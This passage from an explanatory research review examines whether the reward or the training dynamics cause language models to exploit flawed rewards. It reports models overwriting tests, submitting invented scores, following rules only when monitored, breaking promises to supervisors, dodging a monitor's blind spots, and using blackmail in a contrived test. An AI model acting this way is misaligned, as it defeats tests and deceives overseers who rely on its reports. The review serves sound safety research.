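Barzdukas and colleagues proved that this ratio always rises in the softmax model when one of the best options starts ahead. Under a natural gradient it would stay at 3, so the reward alone doesn't determine the outcome here. Geodesic warns that the results depend on the softmax form and may not carry over to language models.

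Chance matters as well, because real training estimates the gradient from samples. Geodesic simulated runs in which two equally rewarded actions started with equal probabilities. The action that came to dominate differed between runs, and outcomes varied more with small batches and large steps. If two methods each start with a 10% probability and the algorithm samples eight actions per batch, 53% of first batches contain exactly one of them. The update then reinforces only that method, which makes it more likely to appear in the next batch.

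In the version with an exploit, training with the exact gradient led from some starting points to honest work within the length of the run, but some sampled runs from those same points happened to find the exploit early and kept using it.

### Starting from a mixture of policies

Geodesic also applies the model to motives. An agent might complete tasks because it wants to help or because it wants the reward, and both motives might produce the same actions in training. Simulations that started from different mixtures of the two produced indistinguishable training curves, but only the agent that started with more of the helpful motive behaved well in new situations.

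Barzdukas and colleagues produced a similar effect in real language models. They fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model to imitate two characters equally often. Alice answers multiple-choice questions labelled A correctly and refuses those labelled B, while Bob does the reverse. The questions differ only in their labels. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers, training only on questions labelled A.

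The model became Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on questions labelled A and fell from 40% to zero on those labelled B. When the researchers trained on label B instead, the model became Bob and the results reversed. The model could still answer the questions, so the change was in which character it expressed. The theory treats whole policies like the actions in Geodesic's model. Each policy's weight changes according to its current weight times its advantage.

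Another experiment used 20 characters, each of which answered questions carrying any of three labels out of six. Training on labels A, D and F selected the one character that answered questions with all three of those labels. Accuracy rose to about 60% on those labels and fell to zero on the other three.

A third experiment used years as labels. The model started as a mixture of characters, mostly one that refused questions from after 2024, with small shares of two others whose cutoffs were 2025 and 2026. Training on questions from 2025 made the 2025 character dominant, and further training on questions from 2026 made the 2026 character dominant. Accuracy on questions from 2027 stayed at zero throughout because no character in the mixture answered them.

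These setups are artificial, and Barzdukas and colleagues present them as proof that such failures can happen, not that they are common. *Select and Improve* (2026) also found selection among existing strategies in controlled experiments, where reinforcement learning led the model to use the reasoning pattern best suited to each kind of problem, out of those it had already learned.

The same thing can happen at an oversight boundary if training covers only supervised situations. An agent that always follows a rule then gets the same reward as one that follows it only when watched. In *Training Natural Schemers*, Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) found that a model's traits before reinforcement learning could determine which of these policies it learned. They compared how often models followed a company rule with and without monitoring. In models with certain traits, the average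 gap ranged across environments from 1 to 18 percentage points before reinforcement learning and from 43 to 95 afterwards.

A control model without those traits, trained on the same reward, showed no such gap in two of three environments and a partial gap in the third. This is stronger evidence about oversight than most results on exploits, because the experiment directly varied whether someone was watching. But the three environments were similar, and the control model had received much less fine-tuning, so the traits may not account for the whole difference.

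### Exploit examples in the warm start

Before reinforcement learning, language models usually go through supervised fine-tuning, which trains them to imitate example answers. Another model often writes these examples, and some may contain exploits. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when they do. The models had to combine given numbers to reach a target value and write the solution as code. A model could also pass the test by changing the target or rewriting the test itself.

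OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the examples, and it sometimes cheated when it couldn't find a solution. The researchers kept every example that passed the test, as developers commonly do. About 190 of the 15,599 examples, or 1.2%, were cheats.

Without the warm start, only two of eight models learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. With it, several others did too, and Qwen2.5-7B cheated in 96% of its final answers. The researchers then removed the cheats, which made up 1.2% of the warm-start examples, and repeated the same reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B's cheating stayed near zero, and it solved about 78% of the problems honestly. Since the reward was the same in both runs, the difference came from those few examples.

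The warm start also affected how the model cheated. Qwen2.5-7B overwrote the test in nearly every case, while a smaller model that had learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone changed the target number.

Some models were more prone to cheating than others. Llama 3.1-8B hardly cheated even after the contaminated warm start. In smaller models, Khalifa and colleagues kept the number of examples at 2,000 and varied the share that were cheats. Llama 3.2-3B reached a cheating rate of about 80% whether the share was 5%, 10% or 20%, though it got there sooner with more cheats. Qwen2.5-3B reached only about 19% with a share of 5%, compared with 45% to 52% with the larger shares. The Llama 3.2-3B results fit the idea that the starting policy only sets the delay, but the Qwen2.5-3B results don't, at least within the length of these runs.

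EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports a similar difference between model families. Reinforcement learning produced fewer exploits than expected in Qwen 3 models. In fine-tuning experiments, OpenAI's GPT-OSS models generalized from exploiting one coding problem to exploiting others much more readily than Qwen 3 models did.

### Predicting which exploit comes first

If updates depend on probability times advantage, the first exploit should be predictable before training. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested this in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* with language models that graded mathematics answers. These judges sometimes accept empty answers, such as a lone bracket or the words "Thought process:". The researchers put 14 such patterns into the warm start of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model at different rates.

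A pattern's exposure is the number of times per update that the model would produce it and the judge would accept it. Each update used 256 answers, so a pattern that the model produces 1% of the time and the judge accepts 60% of the time has an exposure of about 1.5. A pattern with rates of 4% and 20% has an exposure of about 2.0, so it should appear first even though the judge accepts it less often.

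Exploitation began in 12 of the main runs, and in all 12 the first pattern exploited was the one with the highest exposure. The judge's acceptance rate alone correctly predicted that pattern in six of these runs, and the model's starting rate alone did so in two. Doubling the exposure roughly halved the number of updates before exploitation began. None of the three control runs without planted patterns showed exploitation in 300 updates, while all three matching runs with planted patterns did.

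The starting policy determined which pattern the model exploited first, but that exploit didn't always last. In four runs with two planted patterns, the judge accepted the less common pattern more often, and in three of those runs it had replaced the first by update 300. Lyu and colleagues explain this by the same mechanism as in the toy model. Once the first pattern fills most of a group, the average reward rises to that pattern's own acceptance rate, and only a pattern that the judge accepts more often still has a positive advantage.

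Exploitation also occurred only on hard problems. On these problems, an accepted exploit was often the only rewarded answer in its group, so group normalization gave it about 2.6 times the advantage it had on easy problems. A warm start that makes a model better at the task could therefore reduce exploitation during training, even if it doesn't make exploits rarer at the start.

The planted patterns made up about a quarter of the warm-start examples in the main runs, far more than developers would normally allow. Lyu and colleagues also ran six tests in which the patterns made up only 3% to 3.8% of the examples, and exposure predicted the first exploit in all six. Only 19 of 174,760 answers from the original model contained such a pattern.

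Rates this low are hard to measure. EleutherAI tried to estimate them during training by steering a model towards exploits and then correcting for the steering. Early in training, the estimates were too low by orders of magnitude.

A warm start can also help a model learn from a flawed reward. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) compared five starting points for reinforcement learning with scarce data, noisy rewards, or proxy rewards computed without correct answers. What the models learned carried over to new problems only if they had first been fine-tuned on examples with written-out reasoning. Additional pretraining strengthened this effect but could not replace the reasoning examples.

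### Where Gemini's safety properties come from

Most of these experiments used small models and planted behaviours. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* (2026) looked at production models. The researchers took Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash after pretraining, gave them supervised fine-tuning but no reinforcement learning, and compared the resulting models with the released ones.

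The two scored similarly on most safety tests, including one that measured how often the model cheated against a timing script when told to speed up a program. The similar scores suggest that much of Gemini's tendency to cheat, or not to, was already present before reinforcement learning. Google DeepMind cautions that this finding may not hold for other model families or future versions of Gemini. The fine-tuning examples may also come from models that have been through reinforcement learning, in which case the behaviour could have started in that training and Gemini could have learned it by imitation.

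Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (2026) found that when fine-tuning examples give a model a bad trait, removing the examples that show the trait often works poorly. The researchers fine-tuned Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts with answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro. The resulting model often expressed doubt that the year was 2026, and it used blackmail in a contrived test. Both traits mostly disappeared when the answers to the same prompts came from other companies' models instead.

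The researchers then limited their changes to the 734 prompts with at least one answer that mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's answers to these prompts removed the confusion about dates, but deleting the prompts had almost no effect. The results were similar for blackmail, where they changed 540 prompts that led to role-play. Deletion may have little effect because the remaining examples contain milder versions of the trait and still teach it. Replacement answers give the model examples of what to do instead.

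Khalifa and colleagues got a much better result from deletion, perhaps because an exact check of the arithmetic could find every cheat. No such check exists for doubt about the date, which can affect many answers slightly. Google DeepMind didn't test filtering on exploits or follow filtering with reinforcement learning, so its results don't contradict those of Khalifa and colleagues. But a vague tendency to test the limits of a rule might be more like the Gemini traits than like an edited test file.

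The starting policy also depends on pretraining. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that pretraining on texts about how AI systems behave affected a model's behaviour, and that later training weakened this effect but did not remove it. OpenAI pointed out in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* that earlier studies had not tested whether such effects survive the reasoning training that the most capable models receive. Geodesic Research, which worked on *Alignment Pretraining*, now accepts that pretraining alone isn't enough for models that go through full production training.

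## How can the objective's share be told apart from the optimizer's?

An agent may respect an oversight boundary because the objective makes that the best choice, or because training happened to lead there. If the objective is responsible, engineers can expect the agent to keep respecting the boundary when they train for longer or use a better optimizer, but otherwise either change could end that behavior.

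### Two kinds of credit

A property comes from the objective if every policy with close to the highest possible expected reward has it. It comes from the training dynamics if it appears after some training paths but not others.

In the running example, with a penalty of 100 above the line at 50, the highest possible reward is 50. Suppose a policy counts as near-optimal if it earns at least 49 on average. A draw at or below the line earns at most 50, and a draw above it earns at most 0, so a policy that crosses with probability p earns at most 50(1 − p) on average. A near-optimal policy can therefore cross on at most 2% of its draws, so the objective explains why crossings are rare among near-optimal policies.

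The objective does not explain a wide margin, because any policy that earns at least 49 has an average draw between 49 and 51. The agent with σ = 2 keeps its average draw 4.9 below the line and earns only 44.4 because the designers fixed its randomness.

The objective's safe optimum does not help an agent that never reaches it, such as the one that starts at 80 and climbs to the top of the range.

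Sometimes two behaviors score almost equally under the objective. If inspectors catch 49.9% of crossings, stopping at 50 earns 50 and going to 100 earns 50.1 on average. Both are near-optimal, so the starting point and step size determine which one the agent learns.

### Three agents near 40

Suppose three agents all choose about 40 on average, with the line at 50. The first has σ = 5 and stays well below the line because of its own noise. The second has σ = 2 and a KL penalty with β = 0.4 that pulls its mean toward a reference mean of 30. The third also has σ = 2 but no KL penalty, and its engineers stopped training while the mean was still rising. The table shows where each mean settles if training continues under three conditions.

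| Agent | No other change | KL penalty removed | Line moved to 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy, σ = 5 | 39.8 | 39.8 | 79.8 |
| Held by a KL penalty | 40.0 | 45.1 | 40.0 |
| Unfinished | 45.1 | 45.1 | 85.1 |

No single test separates all three agents. Longer training identifies the unfinished agent, since the other two stay where they were. Removing the KL penalty moves the agent that depended on it, but the unfinished agent ends up in the same place. When the oversight boundary moves, all the agents follow it except the one held by the KL penalty.

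Tests that extend training may also need to extend it a lot. In Geodesic's three-action model, honest work stayed above 90% for hundreds of updates before the exploit replaced it. Two openly published language models allow a similar comparison in real systems. *Tracing Eval Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3* reports that OLMo-3-32B-Think and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think had the same base model, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning data. The newer model had about three more weeks of reinforcement learning and said roughly twice as often that it was being tested, an increase that measuring only the older model would have missed.

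Tests that continue from the current policy can miss a distant policy that earns more reward. Suppose inspectors catch only 40% of crossings and a KL penalty holds an agent with σ = 5 near 40. When the engineers remove the penalty, the mean rises to 42.4 and stops, because small steps cannot get past the dip in reward beyond it. Going to 100 would earn more, but the test makes it look as if the objective keeps the agent safe. Starting new runs from several means would reveal the higher reward.

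Repeating a run with different random seeds shows how much its outcome depends on chance. *From Optimal Policies to Individual Differences* (2026) criticizes reducing such runs to their best or average score, because early experiences can push learning in a particular direction. Its example is the "hot stove effect", in which a learner neglects an option after one bad early outcome.

Many of the language-model experiments on exploits used three seeds or fewer. If 63% of all possible runs ended with an unsafe agent, three safe runs in a row would still happen 5% of the time. Ten safe runs would rule out an unsafe share above 26% with 95% confidence, and 59 would rule out a share above 5%. Changing the seed varies only the chance events in training. The agent that starts at 80 ends on the wrong side with every seed, so agreement between seeds does not prove that the objective is responsible.

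All of these tests need a measure of behaviour that is separate from the reward. *In Open RLVR, Improvement Depends on the Instrument* examines reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the answers. In many open-source setups, the same code extracts the answer, calculates the reward and reports the accuracy. With a small Qwen model and school math problems, one run could count as a success, a failure or a reversal depending on how the experimenter measured it. The study used a single seed, but the same problem would affect any attempt to explain a change in behaviour.

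### Why a percentage of credit does not work

The most direct test is to change one factor and keep everything else fixed. Doing this for two factors at once gives a two-by-two comparison, here of the penalty, which is part of the objective, and the policy's randomness, which the designers hold fixed during training.

| Penalty | Spread σ | Best margin below the line | Chance of crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
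| 100 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.15% |
| 400 | 0.5 | 1.7 | 0.03% |
| 100 | 2 | 4.9 | 0.7% |
| 400 | 2 | 5.9 | 0.15% |

The margins come from the earlier rule that balances the slope of the reward against the height of the bell curve at the line. Quadrupling the noise adds between 3.4 and 4.2 to the margin, while quadrupling the penalty adds 0.2 to 1.0. Even multiplying the penalty by 100 at σ = 0.5 would raise the margin only from 1.5 to 2.1.

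The margin increases by 4.4 from its smallest value to its largest. The penalty accounts for 5% of that increase if the designers raise it before the noise, and 23% if they raise the noise first. Averaging the two gives 14%, but that figure applies only to these particular changes.

Dividing the margin into shares stops making sense at the extremes, because the margin requires both noise and a penalty. Without noise, the best choice is exactly 50 for any penalty large enough to deter crossing, so a larger penalty doesn't widen the margin. Without a penalty, there is no margin, however noisy the agent is.

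The answer also depends on what the designers measure. The chance of crossing depends only on the ratio of the noise to the penalty, so quadrupling both leaves it at 0.15%. Noise and the penalty therefore affect crossings equally and in opposite directions, but noise affects the margin far more than the penalty does.

Other training settings can change how much the penalty matters. With the group-normalized estimator described earlier, a penalty ten times larger hardly changed the agent's behaviour. An experimenter who used only that estimator would wrongly conclude that penalties have little effect.

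A change to the objective and a change to the starting policy can have the same effect. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* measured how much a language model's written reasoning affects its final answer. In Qwen2.5 models, rewarding correct answers improved accuracy but did not reliably make the reasoning matter more. A small amount of supervised fine-tuning beforehand helped, and so did an extra reward for reasoning that affected the answer. A team that used both could not tell from the final model alone how much each had contributed.

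### What real comparisons mix together

Experiments with large agents rarely change only one thing. PPO code, for example, contains details that the algorithm's main formula leaves out, such as rescaled rewards, normalized observations and a learning rate that falls over time. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) tested the effect of these details by removing them from PPO and adding them to TRPO. They accounted for most of PPO's advantage in reward over TRPO, and they changed how well both algorithms kept each update within a trust region.

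A safety comparison could go wrong in the same way. Optimizer implementations often clip each reward to a fixed range, such as −10 to 10, and penalties of 100 and 1,000 can then have the same effect. If the code for only one of two optimizers did this, the experimenter would wrongly believe that both had faced the same objective.

Comparisons between released language models are harder still to interpret. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on multi-step tasks with files, a command line and opportunities to cheat. Two of them, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, share an architecture and pretraining, but V3's later training relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, while R1-Zero went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. V3 used exploits in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero in 13.9%.

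In one task, R1-Zero had to build a prediction program and report its accuracy. It read the script that would check its submission and noticed that the script never loaded the program. It then submitted invented scores and an empty file.

Thaman tested each model on 40 separate tasks and on chains containing another 140. The two percentages are consistent with one exploit and 25 exploits out of 180, a gap too large to attribute to chance. But as Thaman acknowledges, the comparison cannot identify the cause, because all of the models' later training differed. Reinforcement learning may have taught R1-Zero to cheat, or supervised fine-tuning may have taught V3 not to. The rewards, training tasks and optimizer settings could also have contributed.

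A better test would compare four versions of the same pretrained model: one with neither kind of training, two with one kind each, and one with both. Both reinforcement learning runs would use the same reward. Khalifa and colleagues came closer to this when they removed the cheats from the warm start and repeated the same reinforcement learning.

Changing the environment reduced exploits in Thaman's benchmark without further training. Measures such as hiding the grader's files cut the average exploit rate by 5.7 percentage points, or 87.7% in relative terms, which implies a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%. The models solved the tasks about as often as before. Their tendency to look for shortcuts may not have changed, so a low exploit rate in one environment is weak evidence about which part of training caused it. Models with almost no exploits on the standard tasks also cheated more on harder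 versions.

### How far the reward determines the result

Researchers disagree about how much the reward alone can predict. Some argue that strong optimization ends wherever the reward is highest, so the details of training mainly affect how soon the agent gets there. The boat that circled for points supports this view, as does the theorem by Barzdukas and colleagues that the highest-reward options eventually take over in the softmax model.

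*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* traces a more recent exploit to the reward. Language models had to infer a general rule, such as "trains carrying red cars go east", from examples. The checker tested only whether an answer gave each example the right label. Models trained with this reward stopped inferring rules and listed the labels of individual trains instead. The checker accepted these lists, so the models lost no reward by leaving out the rule.

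On this view, designers should fix the checker. But a reward often leaves several policies tied, and a real run may end long before it reaches the best one, as the long delays in the softmax model show.

By contrast, Alex Turner argued in the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward strengthens whatever computations produced the agent's actions and does not automatically become the agent's goal. An agent that has never tried to tamper with its reward signal has received no reinforcement for tampering, even if tampering would yield the most reward. What an agent learns therefore depends on what it tries. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues for intervening in exploration, since the reward can only evaluate the policies and motivations that exploration reaches.

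This account explains why an agent can stay safe for a long time under a flawed reward. It predicts less about agents that explore widely or can reason about untried actions. The debate resumed when language models began to exploit their tests more often. One commenter on *2025-Era Reward Hacking Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* argues that the evidence counts against models being pure reward optimizers, but still expects reinforcement learning to make sufficiently capable models at least partly "fitness-seekers", which pursue whatever training tends to reinforce.

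A reward can leave undetermined the language of a model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before it answers. Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, proves that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards permits this language to drift without limit from normal usage, while supervised fine-tuning does not. In Koller's experiments, drift arose when models had to learn reasoning that the base model could not already produce. Koller also proves that constraining the drift constrains the expected reward, so a rule that keeps the reasoning readable may rule out some of the best policies. The drift therefore cannot be assumed to come entirely from the training dynamics, as it would if it did not affect reward.

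### How training selects traits

Trait selection theories combine the two positions. They treat a tendency such as caution, or reasoning about the grader, as a trait that becomes more or less common during training. If a share p of attempts has a trait, then under a natural gradient the share changes at the rate

p(1 − p) · (average reward with the trait − average reward without it)

Suppose 20% of attempts mention the grader, and these succeed 70% of the time while the others succeed 60% of the time. The share of attempts that mention the grader then rises at first by about 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.016, or 1.6 percentage points, per unit of training time. Mentioning the grader becomes more common even if it doesn't cause the extra success, as long as it occurs more often in the successful attempts.

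*Physics of RL* (2026) applies this idea to reward-seeking, the habit of reasoning about what will earn reward and acting on it. According to the essay, whether reward-seeking should displace task-specific skills depends on how common it is at the start, how much better it works at first, how quickly each approach improves with practice, and how well each carries over between environments.

A simplified version has an exact solution. Suppose a language model can either reason about the grader, which always succeeds, or use a task-specific skill, which succeeds half the time at first and improves with use. At the start, the model reasons about the grader in 0.1% of attempts. The log-odds of reasoning about the grader grow at a rate equal to the difference in success rate between the two approaches. The log-odds that the skill succeeds grow at a rate equal to the share of attempts that use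 it.

In a single environment, grader reasoning ends at 0.2% of attempts (0.1% ÷ 0.5). By then the skill works every time, so grader reasoning no longer has an advantage and further training changes nothing.

Adding environments can change the result greatly. Suppose each update favouring grader reasoning carries over to every other environment at half strength, while the specific skills do not carry over at all. With n environments, grader reasoning then spreads T = 1 + (n − 1)/2 times as fast as with one, and its final share is 0.1% × 2^T, capped at 100%.

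| Environments | T | Final share of grader reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.2% |
| 5 | 3 | 0.8% |
| 11 | 6 | 6.4% |
| 17 | 9 | 51% |
| 21 | 11 | nearly 100% |

A model with perfect specific skills and a model that always reasoned about the grader would both earn full reward in every row. Because the objective rewards both equally, the grader reasoning here is due to the training dynamics. If the specific skills carried over as well as grader reasoning does, grader reasoning would stay at 0.2% however many environments the designers added.

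In the fuller simulations in *Physics of RL*, more varied training also favours reward-seeking, provided that reward-seeking has an advantage on average and carries over at least as well as the specific skills do. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments are needed for it to become dominant. The essay warns against taking the details seriously. It sorts every attempt into one of two types and assumes that practising a task without reasoning about the grader does not help attempts that include such reasoning. It proposes small experiments to measure each quantity in language models.

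*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework that measures the training pressures behind a trait's rise or fall, and tests it on language models. The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work across environments. If such measurements prove reliable, engineers could identify and remove the pressure that makes an unwanted trait spread, which would be more useful than knowing an overall percentage.

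Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, cautions that rewarding a behaviour improves the model's skill at it and also strengthens whatever motivation led to it, at the expense of other motivations. The effects on motivations are currently hard to predict.

### Reward-seeking in o3 and Olmo 3

Reward-seeking and exploiting a reward are easy to confuse, but Meinke (2026) separates them with examples in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*. The circling boat exploited its reward but had no concept of a grader. A language model is reward-seeking without exploiting anything if it sees that it could cheat on a test but solves the task honestly because it reasons that the grader would probably catch it.

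Such a model behaves like an honest one as long as the grader rewards honesty, so its behavior in training doesn't show which kind it is. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) compares it with an agent rewarded for collecting a coin in a game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right instead of seeking the coin. Both strategies earned full reward, so the reward did not determine which one the agent learned.

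To separate the two kinds of language model, Højmark and colleagues changed what the models believed about the grader. They fine-tuned one copy on invented articles and textbooks, according to which the grader rewards a certain style of code while users or developers prefer the opposite style. A second copy read the reverse. The shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), defines the grader gap as

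rate of the style when the grader prefers it − rate of the style when the grader opposes it

The other authority always prefers the opposite, so the gap is negative for a model that follows users and positive for one that follows the grader. Using both copies helps cancel the general effect of reading so much about one style.

The measurements covered successive checkpoints from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3, without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in favour of the grader tended to grow as training continued. The gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little, which suggests that the models had not simply become more responsive to any instruction in the documents.

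Another test measured honesty by requiring the model to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then giving it a task it could complete only by using that tool.

| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards task completion | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The effect of the belief grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A model like the late checkpoint might respect a review threshold only while it believes that someone checks.

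Højmark and colleagues tested the measure on models with known tendencies. The average gap was 86 points in a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to exploit rewards, and 33 in the unmodified model. The gap changed much less in a similar version of Kimi K2.5, which matched Redwood's impression that this model had learned the habit less thoroughly.

The o3 result tests longer training and shows that reinforcement learning can change a model in ways that ordinary performance may not reveal. It does not separate the objective's effect from the optimizer's, because it follows one run with one training setup. The growth could depend on the variety of tasks, flaws in their graders, the starting model or the optimizer. The trend also varied between tests.

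*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports an unsuccessful attempt to reproduce the effect in Olmo 3, whose developers publish checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. The attempt was a project for the ARENA training course.

The Olmo result counts against the idea that any reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards makes a model reward-seeking. Olmo's comments about being tested did increase, but a model can notice a test without changing its behaviour to please the grader. The Olmo result does not refute the o3 result, because the two models had different starting points and training, and trait selection theories expect reward-seeking to emerge only under some conditions.

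To find the cause, researchers would need to start from the same model each time and vary the number of environments, the quality of the graders and the optimizer separately. They could then apply the same test to each trained model.

### Confining what an exploit teaches

Ordinary penalties for exploits change the reward, while GRAFT, which Turner helped develop, keeps the reward and changes which parts of the network learn from each attempt. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*.

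In one experiment, Qwen3-8B was trained on the arithmetic puzzles from *Countdown-Code*, in which a model can pass by tampering with its own test. An automatic monitor detected cheating when the model replaced the test with one that always passes, but not when the model changed the puzzle or removed the rule that each number may be used only once.

With a penalty for flagged answers, the model stopped replacing the test and instead learned to remove the rule, which it did in about 26% of its answers. An engineer who relied on the monitor would have seen no cheating. The size of the penalty made no qualitative difference.

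In a small task, another model earned a reward of 1 for correctly naming the colour of a banana and 0.1 more for each use of "actually", "exactly", "quite" or "indeed". The monitor missed "indeed", so when the other three words were penalised, answers with "indeed" earned the most, and the model learned to use it consistently.

GRAFT adds two sets of new parameters to the network, one to keep and one to discard. Answers that the monitor does not flag update both sets. Flagged answers update only the set to be discarded, at double strength. After training, the engineers remove that set. Flagging never changes the reward, so an exploit gets no extra reward for escaping the monitor.

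The method also trains the model on separate programming problems that offer no way to cheat. For these, it switches off the discardable parameters so that the remaining network learns to work without them. The comparison below gives approximate cheating rates on the puzzles, averaged over eight runs for GRAFT and three for the others.

| Training | Rate of cheating |
|---|---|
| Penalty for flagged answers | 26% |
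| Added parameters removed, but no routing by the monitor | 22% |
| GRAFT | nearly 0% |

The control run without routing used the same reward on the puzzles and the same extra problems, and the engineers still removed one set of parameters at the end. The difference of about 22 percentage points therefore comes from how training used the monitor to direct the updates. Before the removal, the GRAFT model replaced the test in up to 38% of its answers. After the removal, its solve rate on a version of the puzzles where cheating was impossible was about 16 percentage points higher than the starting model's.

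This is strong evidence that changing the updates can prevent exploits without fixing the reward. But the final model does not maximise that reward, because cheating would still earn more. Ordinary training on the same puzzles could teach it to cheat again.

The tests on six small tasks, including the banana question, separated the objective's effect from the optimizer's less cleanly, because Ward and colleagues also changed part of the objective by penalizing flagged answers whenever the discardable parameters were switched off. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) also note in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that the experiments used only small models and simple monitors. A more capable monitor would miss different exploits, and nobody yet knows whether the discardable parameters would capture those too.
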